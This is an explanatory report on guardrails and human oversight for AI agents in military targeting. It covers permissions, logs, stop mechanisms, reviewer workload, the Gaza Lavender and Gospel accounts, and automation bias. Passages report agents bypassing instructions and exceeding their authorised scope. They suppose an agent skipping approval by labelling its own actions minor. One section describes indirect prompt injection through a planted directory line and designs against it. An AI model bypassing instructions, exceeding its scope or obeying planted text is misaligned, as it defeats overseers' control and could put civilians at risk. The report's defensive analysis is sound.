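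Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes more fully where this could lead, though its claims come from a company building such agents for the Pentagon. The alerting agents it describes would watch many sensors and, when one detected something unusual, point others at the same place. When bandwidth is limited, they would drop or summarize data from areas they rank as less critical. The planning agents would use simulations to compare courses of action. They are part of Thunderforge, a prototype being tested at the Indo-Pacific and European commands.

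Turning a second sensor towards the shed could have helped, since a drone picture at noon would probably show customers among the harvesters. Dropping data is more worrying because, unless the sensor keeps a copy, no reviewer can later check whether the neglected area mattered less.

Scale AI also wants commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In the company's own summary, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argue that having commanders review "every data packet" by hand creates a fatal bottleneck. Keeping people in the loop does not require that much review. A headquarters can let agents search freely and still require a person to approve each change to the target database and each strike. The company concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are immature, which is a reason to keep those approvals for now.

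The cyber security agencies are far more cautious. Their guidance of May 2026 advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote it, yet the Pentagon announced Agent Network less than two months later. The guidance is computer security advice and doesn't bind commanders, who may reasonably accept risks that a bank would refuse, but choosing targets is not a low-risk task. Buyers also couldn't simply ask for a certificate, at least early this year, because the technical standards were still to be developed. NIST, the American standards institute, launched a programme to develop them in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

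### Instructions and locks

A guardrail can be an instruction to the agent or a restriction enforced by the software around it. An agent will usually follow the instruction "do not change any record", but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives. In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their agents had exceeded their authorized scope, and The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* links such incidents to the concern about military agents. If the agent's account has no permission to write to the database, the record stays the same whatever the model outputs. Anyone told that a system has guardrails should therefore ask which ones the software enforces.

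Read-only access is the guardrail that takes the least effort. An agent that can search the target database but not edit it cannot reset a site's date of last verification or merge the shed with another building. A person has to type in each correction, which takes a minute or two. The agencies illustrate the risk of broader access with an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. When a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

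Read-only access to a database is not enough if the agent can write elsewhere. For example, an agent might save its summary of Site 114 in a shared folder. The next agent could then find the summary and count it as a second source for the old military label, even though nobody has edited the database.

Permissions by task narrow the access further. An agent checking Site 114 might get records about that site only, for one hour, under its own identity instead of the analyst's. Someone who hijacks the agent then gains very little. Task permissions also prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent with wide access carries out requests for a user who lacks it. Without them, an analyst cleared only for imagery could learn what is in an intercepted message by asking the agent for a summary. The software has to check permission at every request, because an agent checked only at start-up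 may keep its access after somebody has withdrawn it.

But narrow permissions can also keep an agent from finding relevant information. An agent confined to the main targeting database would have missed the analysts' remarks about the school at Minab, as people did. For this kind of check, the permission should cover a small area and a short time but many sources. Seven systems may have seven owners, and persuading them all could take weeks, so a headquarters has to arrange access before it needs it.

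The agent also has to be good at the particular task, since one that is excellent at reading radar data may be poor at matching addresses. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and take responsibility for the risk themselves. He cites tests by METR, a research organization, in which the model Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols runs his own agents as a hobby, but the test results do not depend on that work.

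A list of approved sources and tools keeps out forged websites and malicious tools with familiar names. Somebody has to maintain the list, and it may well leave out local business directories because no intelligence agency vouches for them. For Site 114, that would remove the only record of the machinery dealer. "Approved" should therefore mean that staff know where a source comes from, not that its contents are true, since the wrong label at Minab was in an official database.

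Agents choose tools, including databases, partly by their short descriptions, and the agencies report that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If one database is described as "authoritative target records" and another as "miscellaneous remarks", an agent may never open the second. To avoid this, both descriptions can be rewritten in neutral language, which takes five minutes.

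### Text planted for an agent to read

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. A sentence in a document can therefore act as an instruction, a problem called indirect prompt injection. For example, someone who can edit a web page the agent will read could add an instruction to ignore other records for a particular address.

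Intelligence work is unusually exposed to planted text because the enemy wrote much of the material. A bank can tell its agents to ignore documents from strangers, but captured papers and intercepted messages are among an intelligence staff's best sources. The enemy could plant text in them to hide a depot or to draw an attack onto a civilian building.

The agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions and a clear order of priority among the texts an agent receives. They say controls on input can "partially mitigate" such risks, and at present no one can promise much more. A stronger design separates reading from acting, in line with their advice to give different agents different roles. One agent reads the hostile text and has no tools. It can return only fixed fields, such as a place, a date and one of ten kinds of use, and ordinary software rejects anything else, so a planted command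 cannot reach the agent that has the tools.

This loses some nuance, because a remark that soldiers still visit the shed on Fridays doesn't fit into the fields either. Planted text can also still push the reading agent towards the wrong one of the ten uses. And if the enemy falsely writes that a depot is a clinic, the field will contain "clinic". People fall for such lies too, and the remedy in both cases is to find a source that the enemy does not control.

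### When the combination is more sensitive than its parts

A fuel delivery, a change in the tanker schedule and a list of crews with current missile qualifications may each be unclassified, but together they could show when and where an air raid will start. American classification rules therefore allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items. Making such a compilation once took a person an afternoon and some skill, but an agent may do it by accident while answering a question about fuel.

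The combined answer can then end up in a system with weaker protection than it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that accumulating information makes agents attractive to attackers, since an intruder gets the combined picture without having to assemble it. Giving each answer the highest classification among its sources fails here because every source was unclassified. A headquarters can instead limit which kinds of data an agent may combine on an unclassified network, and have a person check the result before it goes anywhere else.

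That person may be slow or wrong. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* covers an October 2026 memo in which the deputy secretary complained that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications. It also covers an Air Force notice that mentioned frequent overclassification. If a nervous officer marks everything an agent produces as secret, the local unit that knows the shed may not be allowed to read the draft about it.

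Even a search can leak information. If an agent looks up the shed's coordinates on a commercial website, whoever runs the site can see that somebody is interested in that spot. The headquarters can keep its own copy of the directory and search that instead, but the copy will always be a little out of date.

### Approval before anything takes effect

An agent has an outside effect when it changes something beyond its own notes, for example by editing a shared record, messaging another unit, turning a camera or sending coordinates to the artillery. If a person has to approve such actions first, that person can stop the agent from acting on a wrong conclusion. The agencies insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent could skip the check if it were allowed to class its own actions as minor.

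If agents make 120 requests a day and each takes three minutes to judge, reviewing them takes six hours of someone's day. That time is easily justified for strikes, but spending it on camera movements makes no sense. Scale AI's alerting agents would lose most of their value if a person had to approve every sensor request. A commander could approve all camera movements within a set area in advance, and require individual approval for changes to the target database and for anything that leads to an attack.

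The approver also has to see the action rather than the agent's description of it. A description such as "Routine update to Site 114" could refer to a corrected spelling or a new target category. Ordinary software can display the changed field with its old and new values. The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But agents that run on the same model and read the same wrong record will tend to agree, so three approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

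### Showing sources and gaps

Guardrails on the answer itself are harder to enforce in software. The agencies want agents to show where the key parts of a response came from. If each claim links to its source record, a reviewer can open the record for "probable launcher" and find a detection score of 0.54. Checking one link takes perhaps half a minute, so checking a card with ten claims would take about five minutes.

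A link can be genuine and still not support the claim. It may lead to another agent's summary instead of the original record, or the model may have added something from its training that isn't in the linked documents. Software can catch some of these errors by checking that quoted words and numbers appear in the linked record, but it can't judge whether the record justifies the conclusion. Links also don't reveal omissions, since a card that leaves out the machinery dealer has no claim about him to link.

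An agent should be required to report missing and conflicting data. Its report should list the sources it searched, those it could not reach, the records it dropped and any that disagree. Ordinary software should compile this list from the query log, because a model told to write it can omit a failed search or describe it as one that found nothing. The model should only explain the conflicts. In uncertain cases, the agencies want agents to stop by default and pass the question to a person.

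Old records often disagree about small things, so an agent that must report every conflict can overwhelm the reviewer with spelling variants. But if the agent reports conflicts only between records it has matched to the same place, it will never flag a directory entry for an address 300 metres away. The report should therefore include every record within a set distance of the place, whether or not the agent rates it as relevant.

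### Step limits, logs and a way to stop

An agent can also keep repeating work without finishing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until they strain the system. A limit on steps stops this and doesn't affect tasks that would have finished within the limit. But it may end a search before the agent reaches the one source that matters, and the answer may still look complete. The software should therefore label the result, for example with "stopped at the limit, two sources not searched". It also has to count the steps of any other agents that the first one starts, because an agent with a limit of 20 steps that can start five others with 20 each can use 120 steps in total.

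Complete logs record each query, result, tool, discarded item and model version. They let an investigator reconstruct what happened, provided that the agent cannot edit them. But if an agent takes 40 steps for each of 300 targets, it creates 12,000 entries, and a person spending five seconds on each would need nearly 17 hours to read them all. People can therefore read only a sample, together with the entries that monitoring software flags.

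The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* argues that the software must also log why it ranked one course of action above another. A language model will readily generate a reason, but that reason may not be what produced the choice. A list of what the agent searched and what it dropped is better evidence of how it made the choice.

The Pentagon already has a similar rule for programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has treated AI-generated code as unverified input and required people to review and approve it where it changes functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record the models and versions they used. No comparable rule for AI-written target summaries seems to be public, but an overseer could copy this one almost word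 for word.

Agents also need people to monitor them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of ten officials building military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. These ten are a small share of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. They may not all use agents. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines was also short-staffed, with only three of its ten positions filled by February.

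The last guardrail is a way to stop the agent. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring and a means of interrupting or halting agents where necessary. This works well for an agent that scans reports all day, but much less well for one that produces options within seconds, because it will have finished before anyone can stop it. Stopping an agent also has to stop any others it started, withdraw their permissions and mark their unfinished results, or a colleague may use an incomplete list. Stopping the agent can't recall coordinates that have already reached a gun crew, so approval has to come before the effect. Staff should also practise working without the agent, since people who can't manage without it will hesitate to stop it.

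### Updating the status of Site 114

An agent that looks for reasons to doubt a target is a better first project than one that proposes targets. Its mistakes usually cause a delay, although a delay can be serious when the target is a real launcher. Army Cyber Command is similarly cautious with agents that defend its networks. Its commander said in October that they start with few permissions, like new human operators, and that he hopes to loosen the guardrails in steps. According to The Vanguard USA, he said that none had strayed yet.

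Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find out whether Site 114 is still in military use and to update its entry. The task comes with preset permissions, which allow the agent one hour, 25 steps, and read-only access to six of the headquarters' seven sources. The seventh is the local unit's slide deck, which its owner has not agreed to share. Somebody has also added an instruction to the dealer's entry in the business directory, for any software that reads it to record the address as a barracks.

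| Point in the task | What the agent does | Where the guardrail acts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the records | Requests Site 114 and, by mistake, Site 207 | Permissions by task: the software refuses the second request |
| Choosing sources | Tries an unfamiliar website | Approved sources: the software blocks it |
| Reading the directory | Processes the dealer's entry, including the planted line | Separate reading agent: it returns only a place, a date and "farm machinery dealer" |
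| Looking at images | Finds eight and discards two as cloudy | Complete logs: the analyst can see which two and open them herself |
| Step 25 | Still has one source to search | Limit on steps: the search ends there |
| Writing the draft | Writes that the site is probably a machinery dealer's and that military use was last observed three years ago | Links to sources: each claim leads to the directory line, the old entry or an image |
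| Finishing the draft | Leaves out the radio emission | Duty to report: the software adds the emission as unresolved and lists two unsearched sources |
| Sharing the draft | Tries to send it to the local unit | Approval: a person first checks whether the combined text is too sensitive to send |
| Changing the entry | Tries to write the new status | Read-only access: the database refuses, and the analyst sees the old and new values and decides |
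| News of a fault in the image dates | Is still running | Stop: the analyst halts the agent, and the software withdraws its permissions and marks the draft unusable |

If no such news arrives, the agent might take two minutes, opening the links might take five, and judging the change might take another two. The job then takes nine minutes instead of two, but the same check by hand could easily take an hour. Getting the slide deck would mean a phone call to its owner and perhaps a day's wait. The draft shows that nobody has searched the deck, so the analyst can decide whether to wait for it.

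None of these guardrails can establish who uses the shed today. The dealer might rent half of it to the army. Based on the evidence in the draft, the status should be "use uncertain", and the date of last verification should not change. Reading the draft and agreeing with it doesn't count as verification, but if the analyst opens this morning's picture at full size and recognizes the harvesters, she can enter today's date for what she saw.

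## Matching the number of recommendations to the time people need

An analyst takes about seven minutes to check the agent's draft about Site 114. At that rate, checking 1,000 sites a day would take nearly 117 hours of work. If nobody calculates this beforehand, the reviewers will probably cope by checking less. Better software can save some of the time, but part of it depends on people's memory, concentration and fatigue.

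### The limits of a careful reviewer

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1997 the psychologists Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed volunteers coloured squares for a tenth of a second and asked, about a second later, whether one had changed. The volunteers were almost perfect with up to three squares and got steadily worse from four to twelve. Weighing facts against each other is harder than remembering colours. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five variables people did no better than guessing.

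At Site 114 the reviewer has to weigh five facts: the age of the database entry, the 400-metre uncertainty of the radio emission, the detection score of 0.54, the directory line and the harvesters. If they appear on five successive screens, she will probably lose track of one. Putting them side by side or writing them down makes the task easier, but it still takes time.

Attention also fades, and sooner than most shift rosters allow for. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had young servicemen watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half hours. Watching a dial is duller than reading target files, so the exact numbers don't apply to that work.

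Searching luggage is a closer comparison. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The better a system is, the rarer its mistakes are, so reviewers may overlook a larger share of them. Two years later Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found, in a similar task, that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. A reviewer should therefore be able to take back an approval easily for a few minutes after giving it.

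Working faster usually means making more mistakes. In a small American trial published in 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five experienced radiologists to read 60 abdominal scans at their normal pace and another 60 about twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 to 16 at the faster pace, although with so few scans the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

Tired reviewers are also poor judges of how tired they are. In a 2003 laboratory study of 48 healthy adults by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, some participants were allowed only six hours in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, they performed as poorly on some tests as they would have after a night or more without sleep, but they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. Six hours in bed is a good night's rest by the standards of many wartime headquarters, so a commander will not learn much by asking staff whether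 they can manage another week.

The last limit comes from people joining the process late. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had left more of the work to it had less situation awareness and took longer to decide once the system failed. They had seen much the same information but had not worked with it. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that the harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

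An analyst who compiled the file on Site 114 herself would remember that the directory search found nothing within 50 metres. A reviewer who receives the finished card has to work that out, so she may need more time per site than the analyst expects. Planners who rely on the system's builders to estimate the review time will probably set it too low.

### How many reviewers, and how long each wait

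The numbers below are invented, except for the arithmetic, and a headquarters would have to measure its own.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each needs 15 minutes of review. That is 250 reviewer-hours a day, enough to keep 10.4 people busy every minute around the clock. But reviewers don't work every minute of a shift. If they are busy 70% of the time, the headquarters needs 15 people on duty at any moment, or 45 over three eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer gets two days off a week, the total rises to 63.

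If the same 15 people work without pause, they supply 360 hours a day, or 21.6 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations. At 5,000 recommendations a day, each gets 4.3 minutes, or about three if the reviewers keep their 30% margin. To spend 15 minutes on each of the 5,000 and keep that margin, the headquarters would need 75 people on duty at a time, or 225 over three shifts.

The 30% margin can look like waste to a commander who is short of staff. It exists because recommendations arrive irregularly. A quiet half hour is gone once it has passed, and a reviewer can't use it later to clear a rush. For a single reviewer who takes 15 minutes on average, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, queueing theory gives

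average wait = 15 minutes × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of time she is busy. The wait is 35 minutes if she is busy 70% of the time, 135 minutes at 90% and 285 minutes at 95%. The last step adds only five percentage points of work but more than doubles the wait.

A group that shares one queue does much better, because somebody is usually free. But the wait still grows sharply near the limit, as it does here for 1,000 recommendations a day:

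| Reviewers on duty | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before anyone opens a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | Less than half a minute |
| 12 | 87% | About 5 minutes |
| 11 | 95% | About 21 minutes |
| 10 | More than 100% needed | No limit: the backlog grows by 40 recommendations a day |

In this example, having three reviewers off sick hardly matters, a fourth absence quadruples the wait, and a fifth makes the work impossible to finish. Recommendations also arrive in larger bursts than the formula assumes. If one satellite pass produces 200 recommendations at once, 15 reviewers who each finish four an hour need more than three hours to clear them.

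Now suppose, again for illustration, that 2% of recommendations are wrong. At 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 are wrong, and reviewers with 21.6 minutes for each recommendation might catch 80% of the errors and miss 4. At 5,000 a day, 100 are wrong, and reviewers have only 4.3 minutes for each recommendation. They would miss 20 errors if they still caught 80%, but 50 if the shorter time reduced their catch rate to half. In that case, five times as many recommendations would produce more than twelve times as many missed errors, with the same software and the same people.

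### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claim about hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked some 37,000 people. One officer, called B. in the article, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

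B. used the 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. The check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a policeman whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. B. said that permission to strike also depended on a separate look at expected civilian harm, though later retellings often treat the 20 seconds as the whole review. The magazine's sources said commanders had loosened the standard for civilian harm as well, and accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

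The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this account. According to their statement (IDF, 2024; updated October 2026), an analyst must independently examine the basis of every suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

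Both sides could be partly right, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. It would be useful to know how long reviews took and how many suggestions analysts rejected, but the army has not published this information. Its descriptions of Lavender also vary. It told reporters for The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Lavender recommends whom an intelligence officer should look into, which is more than a database usually does. +972 Magazine quotes a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and setting a threshold.

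The fullest later account is *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and more than a dozen interviews. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Checking a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, Lavender's predictions had to be supported by two pieces of human-derived intelligence. Commanders cut this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. Another source told the newspaper that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

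*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes in a footnote that the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The article it cites, by Dwoskin, supports only part of this. It shows that many checks took much longer than 20 seconds and that commanders lowered the standard of evidence, but it also describes cases with no corroboration. Twenty seconds is therefore a poor average for the whole system, but may well be accurate for some officers in some weeks. The National also reports the figure, but its source is an outside expert who had heard it, so the report adds little evidence.

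B.'s numbers fit the accepted-risk explanation better than a simple shortage of time. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of his day, he could have spent much longer on each one. According to +972 Magazine, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war, found 90% of them correct, and then received approval to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

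If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, chance alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 2,500 and 5,000. The changing threshold is a larger problem. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure is not a reliable measure of accuracy for those people. Sylvia (2025) argues more generally that a low enough threshold can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. So whoever changes a threshold should have to order a new sample before anyone uses the longer list.

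By a rough estimate, spending 15 minutes checking each of 37,000 people would have taken 9,250 hours of work. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any time, all of them checked targets, and they were busy 70% of the time, they could have finished in under six days. A third as many soldiers would have needed about 17 days. At five hours per person, the full 100 would have needed about 110 days. There was probably enough time for a short check of the evidence on each person, but not for a thorough investigation of every name.

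Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites rather than people, raises the same problem of volume. According to the former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi, analysts used to produce about 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and with Gospel the army got 100 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. That is around 360 per day of fighting, though nobody outside the army knows how many came from Gospel.

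The need for speed also led to less accurate checks. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to estimate how full about 50 buildings were by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing the number of people by the district's usual population. A result of 25% or less produced a green light, and a commander then decided. At 25%, a building that normally houses 40 people could still have ten inside, not counting children without phones. The soldier said that phoning the residents would have been more accurate but much slower. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

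Outsiders still cannot inspect any of these systems, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The published evidence seems to support this.

### When more arrives than people can check

If the 15 reviewers start getting 5,000 recommendations a day instead of 1,000, the headquarters can send them fewer recommendations, check some less thoroughly, find more reviewers or slow the campaign. If it does none of these, each review shrinks to about four minutes without anyone deciding that it should.

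Sending fewer recommendations is the quickest option to arrange. Raising the detection or ranking threshold until the number fits the staff gives reviewers their 15 minutes again, but it removes real launchers from the list along with the grain augers. If the system's scores are reliable, most of the discarded cases will be weaker ones, but that needs testing on a sample of them. The available reviewer-hours should set the limit. In B.'s account, the demand for strikes set it, so the threshold fell just when the staff had run out of strong cases.

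Checking by consequence lets a headquarters keep more of the list. Here is one way to divide 1,000 recommendations:

| If the recommendation is wrong | Number a day | Minutes for each | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts study the wrong place for a while | 800 | 5 | 67 |
| The target database gains a false entry | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| Forces may attack the wrong people | 50 | 120 | 100 |

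The total is 217 hours, compared with 250 if every case got 15 minutes, and each dangerous case gets two hours.

Tiered review by consequence depends on how "consequence" is defined. One intelligence officer defended Lavender to +972 Magazine by arguing that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. That approach also tiers review, but by the target's military value. A family living with someone wrongly marked as a junior militant is in as much danger as one living with someone wrongly marked as a commander, but the check protects them less. For an overseer, the better measure is the harm that would result if the recommendation were wrong.

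Another risk is that the system's own labels may decide the tier. The card describes Site 114 as an armoured unit's workshop, so a program estimating civilian harm might put it in a low tier. A simple rule based on location is safer, such as giving any building in a town the longest review, whatever its label.

Adding staff is the obvious remedy, but it is often the slowest. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the Israeli tools might have been a useful start if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each recommendation. But 225 reviewers can't be trained in a week, and The Washington Post's account of poorly trained soldiers illustrates the risk of assigning whoever is available. New reviewers will also be slower at first, so the plan should count each of them as less than one experienced reviewer.

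Slowing down requires no extra staff but is usually the least popular remedy. It suits fixed sites better than launchers about to fire. As with unverified targets, a recommendation that nobody reads in time should never be approved automatically. It should lapse or return to the queue, and somebody should count how many lapse each day. If the number keeps rising, the commander can see that the other remedies are not working.

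### Is fast oversight only a rubber stamp?

Critics argue that at high speed a person's approval becomes a formality, whatever the rules require. ARI, an American policy group, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people have little time to decide and machines work faster than people can think. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* applies the same term to Maven, citing the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

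The second version is weaker than it sounds. One thousand targets in a day works out at about 86 seconds each, but that figure doesn't show how long staff had to review each target if they worked in parallel and in advance. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day for 60 days would have had almost five hours for each target.

A short review can still be useful. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a missile launcher is standing in an open field, but it is not enough to find out who uses a shed. Even an hour can be useless if the reviewer spends it rereading a card that leaves out the machinery dealer. Approval becomes a formality when the reviewer could not have found the likely errors in the time she had, or could not have refused if she had found them. B.'s statement that he added nothing except a stamp of approval was about right, given what he was checking for.

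A legal minimum time is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. That may make sense for those weapons, but the same minimum for each recommendation on a target list would let one person approve 5,000 recommendations in about seven hours.

Defenders of fast campaigns reply that people still make the judgement, only earlier. This is a good reply where it is true, as it was for Israel's target bank before the war. Analysts confirmed each entry with at least two independent sources and kept it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it before it entered the bank. A commander who used such an entry at short notice relied on careful work by other people.

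But a fast campaign uses up its prepared targets. According to The Washington Post, Israel's target bank ran low, and the army used Gospel to refill it so that the bombing could continue at the same pace. The new targets came when the staff were busiest and the rules of evidence had just been relaxed. In the American campaign, months of preparation may explain the first day's targets, but nobody has published how many of the later ones were on file before the war. Prepared files also go out of date, as apparently happened at Minab, so even an old file needs a short check before the attack.

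Israeli officers made a different kind of early judgement when they tested a sample of Lavender's selections and then trusted the rest, as factories do with batches of goods. A commander can use a sample to estimate how many people on the list are wrongly marked, but not to identify them. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each attack, so testing a sample doesn't satisfy it where a further check of the individual was practicable. If Kahn and colleagues are right that the accepted confidence level mattered more than the officer's 20-second check, the most important human decision was to accept that level. An investigator should ask who made that decision, on what evidence, and whether anyone revisited it when the threshold changed.

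A headquarters that relies on preparation done before a campaign should be able to show that it was done. For each target, it can record when a person last reviewed the evidence, how many minutes the review took, and whether the target's entry existed before the campaign began. It should report prepared and new targets separately, because in combined figures the several hours spent on each old file can hide the few seconds spent on each new one.

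## How people misjudge machine advice

A reviewer who has 15 minutes for each recommendation can still agree with the card without checking it. At Site 114, the shed with the farm machinery, she could open the image at full size and see the harvesters in about a minute. Whether she does depends partly on how often the system was right last week and on who else she thinks has already looked.

People can follow bad machine advice (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). An observer needs to know how often the machine is right to distinguish either error from sensible behaviour, and armed forces publish very little about that. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratories, where researchers know the right answer because they set the task.

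### How reliance builds up

People search less for other evidence when they have a machine's advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Students who had only the gauges responded to about 97% of the events that needed action. Others also had a computer aid that usually pointed events out, and they responded to only about 59% of the events it missed. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about two times in three.

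Professionals also misjudge machine advice. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down although the other instruments were normal. About two thirds later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had never appeared. An officer whom an investigator asks what she checked before a strike may therefore honestly misremember.

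A system's good record makes searching for errors feel pointless. Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time and an analyst carefully checks 50 of its recommendations. The chance that she finds no mistakes is 0.98^50, or 36%. If the system is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the chance is 90%. At 15 minutes a check, she finds an average of one error in every 12.5 hours of work with the first system and one in every 125 hours with the second, so she would very likely start to check less.

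Experiments support this arithmetic. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point study described below, cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. It found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in a system that is wrong 10% of the time, 20 bad recommendations in 1,000 get through. If they catch only 40% in a system that is wrong 2% of the time, 12 get through, though nobody will be expecting them.

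People also stop paying attention to confirmation prompts they see too often. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages and required the operator to press a key to proceed. Operators did so dozens or hundreds of times a day, because the messages rarely meant anything. When the machine did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and gave the patient repeated overdoses. An officer who presses an "approve" button 300 times a shift could likewise start approving without checking.

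Each person also takes less responsibility when several people share it. An analyst may assume that the targeting officer will look at the image, while the targeting officer assumes that the analyst already has. If three people work independently and each catches half of the errors, one error in eight gets past all of them. If each catches only a fifth because they rely on the other two, about half get past. Kahn (2025) similarly argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself remove the risk and can create a false sense of security.

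Whole organizations can keep trusting a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, which did not involve AI, and wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches. Post Office managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

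### Trust among Maven's users

The first users of Project Maven trusted it too little, if anything. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor then helped them use it, and they found it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, the algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of its detections at that stage were wrong.

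A man found hidden in the bushes makes a better story than a hundred false boxes on a screen, and people probably remember him longer, which may partly explain how trust in the software grew. The software also improved, so some of the added trust was surely justified. By 2018 more than 60 sites had it, although many potential users were reluctant. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to pass the Ukrainians as many as 70 possible targets on some days, and 267 on the busiest. A pointed sceptic took over the agency that had absorbed much of the project in 2022, and within a few years he was fully convinced.

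The artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" went through the same change. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss what happens as the time for each decision shrinks. Manson wants to know whether users would first doubt the machine or themselves. Her reporting shows that users came to trust the machine much more, but nobody has published how accuracy changed for each user over the same period. Without that data, it is impossible to tell how much of the new trust was excessive.

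### The West Point experiment

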